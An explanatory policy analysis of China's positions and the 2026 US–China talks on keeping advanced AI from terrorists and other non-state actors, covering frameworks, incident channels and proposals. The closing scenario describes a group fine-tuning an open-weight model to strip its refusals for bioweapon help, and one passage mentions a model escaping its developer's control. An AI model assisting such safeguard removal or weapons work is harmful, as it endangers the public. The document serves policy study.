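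The experts say that AI models train on very large collections of text, which may include basic knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Some systems also look up documents while composing an answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Without proper controls, the experts say, extremists or terrorists could use such systems to learn how to "design, manufacture, synthesize and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons", in the English wording that China Daily quotes. The description of the risk also includes missiles.

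One remedy in the framework is to keep sensitive material on these weapons out of the training data. This would help, but it cannot solve the whole problem the experts describe, because a model that never saw a dangerous paper in training may still find it through retrieval, and a user can train an open-weight model further on whatever data the developer left out. The experts recognise the second danger and warn that open-source models make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models". But Sheehan and Singer find the countermeasure unsatisfying because it amounts to better assessment of how flaws spread from one model to another.

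The Chinese government's November 2025 white paper on arms control ranks above the framework but is less specific about AI. In the section on military AI, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published in English, the government mentions only "proliferation risks". In a later section, it warns that technological progress has created "a more multifaceted risk of non-State actors acquiring WMD" (weapons of mass destruction), but it does not name AI there. It does connect AI with dual-use chemicals, and notes that China held an international workshop on AI and chemical safety with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.

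The same white paper contains a firmer promise about conventional arms. China sells weapons only to sovereign states and "undertakes not to sell weapons to entities with no governmental authorization". Buyers must certify who will use the weapons and must get China's consent before passing them on. The passage does not mention AI, but the policy would presumably cover an autonomous drone sold as a weapon. It does not cover civilian drones or software. This is a rare case of China stating what it will do itself to keep weapons from non-state actors.

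Chinese officials have become more specific about the danger of cyber weapons, but not about terrorists using them. Fu spoke of hackers in 2024, and in August 2026 Sun noted reports that some AI models could attack critical infrastructure. Neither said who might direct such an attack.

The language became more precise, but mainly on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and mainly in a framework that does not commit the government to anything. Sheehan and Singer conclude that the framework was written primarily for Chinese regulators, standards bodies and developers, which makes it better evidence of what Chinese experts worry about than a speech for foreign diplomats.

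### Duties for Chinese developers

In the initiative, China asks "R&D entities" to make AI easier to explain and predict, and to build systems that people can review, monitor and trace. Three months earlier, in *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*, Zhang (2023) made a stronger request that leading technology companies avoid developing or using risky technologies "that may have serious negative consequences". Neither request is legally binding, and neither requires developers to check whether their models could help terrorists.

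The generative AI rules of 2023 do bind companies. A company that offers a chatbot to the public in China must keep it from producing content that advocates terrorism or extremism. The same clause protects the Communist Party's political order, and Sheehan and Singer say that controlling politically sensitive content has been the main motive for China's binding AI rules so far. A ban on advocating terrorism is also poorly suited to preventing weapons instructions, since a chatbot could explain how to make a nerve agent without advocating anything. The rules do not apply to companies that develop AI but do not offer it to the public in China, so they leave open what responsibility a developer has to the rest of the world when foreigners download its model.

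Technical standards could close part of this gap. The framework is voluntary, but work on standards followed both versions quickly. Four months after the first version appeared in 2024, the standards body published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out. Ten days after the second version, the body invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading AI risks.

China already has standards on related subjects. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has translated a final national standard on the safety of generative AI services. In an introductory note, CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* questions how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete fiercely. China also finalised a standard for training data in April 2025. The draft covers people's physical safety and censorship of criticism of the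 Party, according to CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*.

One chapter of the Tsinghua report recommends that the state make Chinese companies and institutes responsible for monitoring their open-source models after release. It also suggests that cloud companies check who rents their computers to train large models, and that governments bring highly capable models under multilateral export controls. These measures would do far more to keep AI from terrorists than the sentence in Xi's initiative, but the Chinese government has not adopted them as its negotiating position.

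## The 2026 talks between Beijing and Washington

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, mainly its military uses. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials. The discussion drifted into politics and trade.

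That November, Xi and President Joe Biden both said that people must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. They signed nothing, and neither made his restraint conditional on the other's. The statement applied only to the two states' own arsenals, not to terrorists. The governments did not formally discuss AI risks again until 2026, according to the newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

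### May: a protocol that only Washington mentioned

During President Donald Trump's visit to Beijing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments would set up a protocol of best practices to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful AI models (Lawder, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, 14 May 2026). The aim was to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models" (quoted in MacCarthy and Schonander). Five weeks earlier the American company Anthropic had announced that its Claude Mythos model could find unknown flaws in software. Officials feared that terrorists or criminals would use it to disrupt financial markets.

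Beijing's account was much less detailed. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's readout of the main talks, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), does not mention AI. Five days later, ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed that the leaders had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Guo did not mention a protocol or non-state actors. Bessent's announcement is good evidence of what Washington wanted, but it does not show that China agreed to it.

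### September: a dialogue and an incident channel

Bessent had expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to happen. On 20 September he met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and said the United States had proposed a way for each government to notify the other of AI incidents that reach "a national security level", according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026). The Xinhua report in China Daily had one sentence on AI, which said only that the teams had discussed it. China's commerce ministry later called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

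Xi met Trump at the White House on 24 September. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) quotes China's readout, in which Xi proposed that the two sides exchange views on AI's risks and benefits and "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". Of everything China published about the 2026 talks, this comes closest to an offer of joint work against terrorists, but Xi did not say whose misuse he meant, and the phrase could equally apply to fraudsters, companies or governments. An American negotiator could point to the 2023 initiative, which does name terrorists, and ask whether Xi had them in mind.

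According to the same readout, Trump agreed that the two countries should "strengthen cooperation on AI". Hours before the meeting, he had posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that "our guardrail is the DOJ", the US Department of Justice. China's version of his remarks may be accurate, but it is a poor basis for predicting American policy.

The two governments' lists of outcomes largely match. Both include a dialogue on risks and benefits, another exchange in November and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the leaders had agreed to use that term instead of AI, according to The New Indian Express' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), but Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) still used "AI". Neither report mentions non-state actors or the protocol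 that Bessent announced in May.

### November: Shenzhen

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, and that they had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that China's public summary of the dialogue did not list testing.

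Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). A day later Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's readout does not include that agreement.

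It is unclear whether the exchange planned for November took place. By 17 November the governments had not announced a date for it, and the Shenzhen readout does not mention a separate session. The leaders' conversation may have replaced it, since Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue.

None of these Chinese statements connects AI with non-state actors. But in another part of the Shenzhen readout, Xi praised the two countries' cooperation against drugs and telephone and online fraud, and said it could go further. Beijing is evidently willing to work with Washington against private criminals.

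### Testing the case for joint work

The statements can look like an opportunity for cooperation. Both governments have called terrorist use of AI a threat, neither would gain from an attack, and they have agreed on a channel for warnings.

Beijing and Washington have both named the threat, but in different places. China named terrorists in the 2023 initiative and at the UN, while Bessent named non-state actors in a description of bilateral talks that Beijing did not confirm. The two governments may also be worried about different models. The alarm in May was about Mythos, an American model. By November Bessent was warning of "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, and he called America's technological lead the best defence against them.

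The claim that neither government would gain from an attack is the strongest of the three. A pathogen would cross borders, and so would the economic damage from a large cyberattack. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites two scholars who compare the global effects of a cyberattack that shut down much of Chinese manufacturing to those of the COVID pandemic. Yet governments can share an interest in preventing attacks and still disagree about who should bear the burden. Limits on open-weight models would mostly affect Chinese companies, while limits on the most capable closed models would mostly affect American ones. The 2024 nuclear statement was easier to agree on because it didn't require either side to give up anything it wanted to keep.

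The channel is the weakest part of the case. The governments have agreed to set it up, but they have not said who will staff it, which incidents they must report or what should happen after a warning. As Bessent describes it, each government would report serious incidents involving its own models. That arrangement is better suited to a model escaping its developer's control than to terrorist misuse, because terrorists might use a model for months without causing anything that looks like an incident.

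Even a basic communication channel could help prevent a dangerous mistake. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warns that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Washington could similarly blame the Chinese state for a terrorist cyberattack carried out with a Chinese AI model, and a quick call to Beijing might prevent that.

### Chips, open models and reciprocity

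American export controls are a constant source of tension. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. The White House has also accused organisations based mainly in China of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, which means training new models on their answers. A commentary from Fudan University's AI governance centre in Shanghai treats the accusation as part of growing pressure within the United States for tighter controls on China.

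MacCarthy and Schonander would keep chip controls out of the safety talks, and so would Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who wants tighter controls. This is sensible advice for Washington, but it may not satisfy Beijing, which complained about barriers to technology in its 2021 position paper. China has also placed the AI dialogue under the trade consultations, where a quarrel over tariffs or chips could easily disrupt it.

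Chinese open-weight models are a harder obstacle because they are part of the threat. MacCarthy and Schonander say that almost all of China's models are open source, a strategy meant to spread them through industry at home and abroad. An evaluation they cite elsewhere found that the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refuses requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models do. Still, they advise Washington not to press Beijing to restrict open models, because China would see this as an attempt to hold back its companies and because the American government encourages open models too.

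Before the New York talks, Bessent said he expected them to cover both open and closed models (Curi and Caputo 2026, *Scoop*). That scope would give Washington something to discuss on its own side.

Both governments talk of "reciprocity", but they may understand it differently. In May, Bessent said that Washington would put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into AI and "roll those out to the world". Cai Cuihong, of Fudan's AI governance centre, wrote in the same week that China would not accept "being folded passively into" rules "defined unilaterally by the US". Access to models is another source of complaint. Anthropic included no Chinese institution in the programme that lets selected organisations use Mythos to repair their software, and its chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Beijing can therefore say that Washington wants China to make its models safer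 while withholding a tool that would help China defend itself.

Each side suspects the other's motives. In July, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race (Asia Times, 2026). In September, Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*).

The two governments also disagree about where rules should come from. Beijing prefers the UN. Trump told the General Assembly the same week as Xi's visit that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control AI, and he opposed global regulation again in Shenzhen, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). This disagreement does not rule out a bilateral arrangement against terrorists, since that would not be a global rule, and Beijing's preference for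 the UN has not kept it out of the dialogue with Washington.

The mismatch of 2024 could return in another form. In July, MacCarthy and Schonander reported a rumour that China might send Cai Qi, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee. They urged Washington to match senior Chinese officials with its own and to send technical experts as well. But trade and finance officials led both sides in New York. Although they were similar in rank and background, the delegations may not have included anyone who knows how to test whether a model can help with biological weapons.

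### Proposals from both countries

The proposals differ mainly in how much each government would have to give up. McGuire's is the most demanding. He wants safety agreements that would probably place some constraints on China's development of AI and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, focuses on crisis management and suggests that the two governments define red lines for several dangers, including AI-enabled cyber operations, threats to biosecurity and the use of AI by non-state actors.

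MacCarthy and Schonander think both ideas are too ambitious at this stage. They propose regular meetings where government specialists would compare ways to test models and reduce a short list of risks, including help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Neither side would offer concessions. They call this approach "parallel," a word they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. Under parallel action, each government adopts a safeguard because it sees a need for it, whether or not the other does the same.

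With parallel action, neither government has to go first, but each will take only the measures it already considers worthwhile. If Beijing decided that open models were worth the risk, comparing testing methods might improve the tests without changing what Chinese companies release. Triolo's approach would do more for the incident channel, since officials could use a red line on non-state use to decide when to call. That line might also be easier to agree on than his other red lines, because it would not restrain either country's army or intelligence services.

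In May, the newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarised overlapping suggestions from Chinese scholars, who do not speak for the government.

- **Xiao Qian** considers a sweeping agreement unrealistic and prefers narrow projects such as technical exchanges on testing, exercises based on AI emergencies, and talks on terminology. She cites the spread of cyber and biological attack capabilities to non-state actors as a pressing risk.
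- **Sun Chenghao**, also at Tsinghua, would extend the 2024 nuclear statement to other nuclear powers and work out its details. He separately lists terrorist misuse among the risks that the two countries should assess together.
- **Cai Cuihong** supports exchanges on incident reporting and on testing methods, provided that they are mutual and limited to high-risk issues. She warns against using AI security as a reason to restrict open-source models, and wants developing countries to have a part in governing AI.

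Xiao's talks on terminology sound dull but could matter a great deal, given how broadly Chinese law defines terrorism and extremism.

Scholars at Brookings and the Tsinghua center where Xiao and Sun work have held an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. MacCarthy and Schonander say that it helped prepare the Geneva talks and has since led to a 2026 Brookings report on a common understanding of AI risks from non-state actors. The dialogue binds neither government, but if it helped bring officials to Geneva, its work on non-state actors could give them a starting point when they are ready to discuss the subject.

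### If terrorists download a Chinese model

Suppose a terrorist group outside China downloads an open-weight Chinese model, retrains it so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests, and uses it to prepare a biological attack.

| Text | Does it cover the case? | What would it ask Beijing to do? |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 position paper | Doubtful, because it concerns military AI and this is a civilian model | At most, reduce "proliferation risks" |
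| 2023 initiative | Yes, because it names terrorists who misuse AI | Work with others to prevent and fight the misuse, by means it does not specify |
| 2026 incident channel | Unclear, because the governments have published no threshold | Warn Washington, if Beijing knows of the plot and considers it a serious incident |

The initiative fits the case best. An American official could cite it to ask for help, and a flat refusal would embarrass Beijing. Yet China could meet the initiative's requirements with just a statement of concern. The initiative also favours open-source AI, so Beijing could cite it to defend the model's release.

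A more practical problem with the channel is that once the group runs the model on its own computers, neither the developer nor the Chinese government can see what the group asks it. A police force or intelligence service already watching the group would probably be the first to learn of the plot. The warning might therefore go from Washington to Beijing, and the governments have not published anything about what Beijing should do when it receives one.

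Chinese officials could still ask the developer how much help the model can give with such an attack, look for suppliers in China and warn other countries. They could also order the developer to take the model down, but this would not remove the copies people had already downloaded. If the group had instead used a chatbot on the developer's own servers, the developer could close the account and hand over its records, so an early warning would be much more useful.

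The best time to act on an open-weight model is before release, when the developer can still test it and keep its weights private. Bessent wants the dialogue to cover this kind of testing. Xi's offer to exchange views on AI's risks is broad enough to include it, but neither government has said that developers should withhold models that fail.
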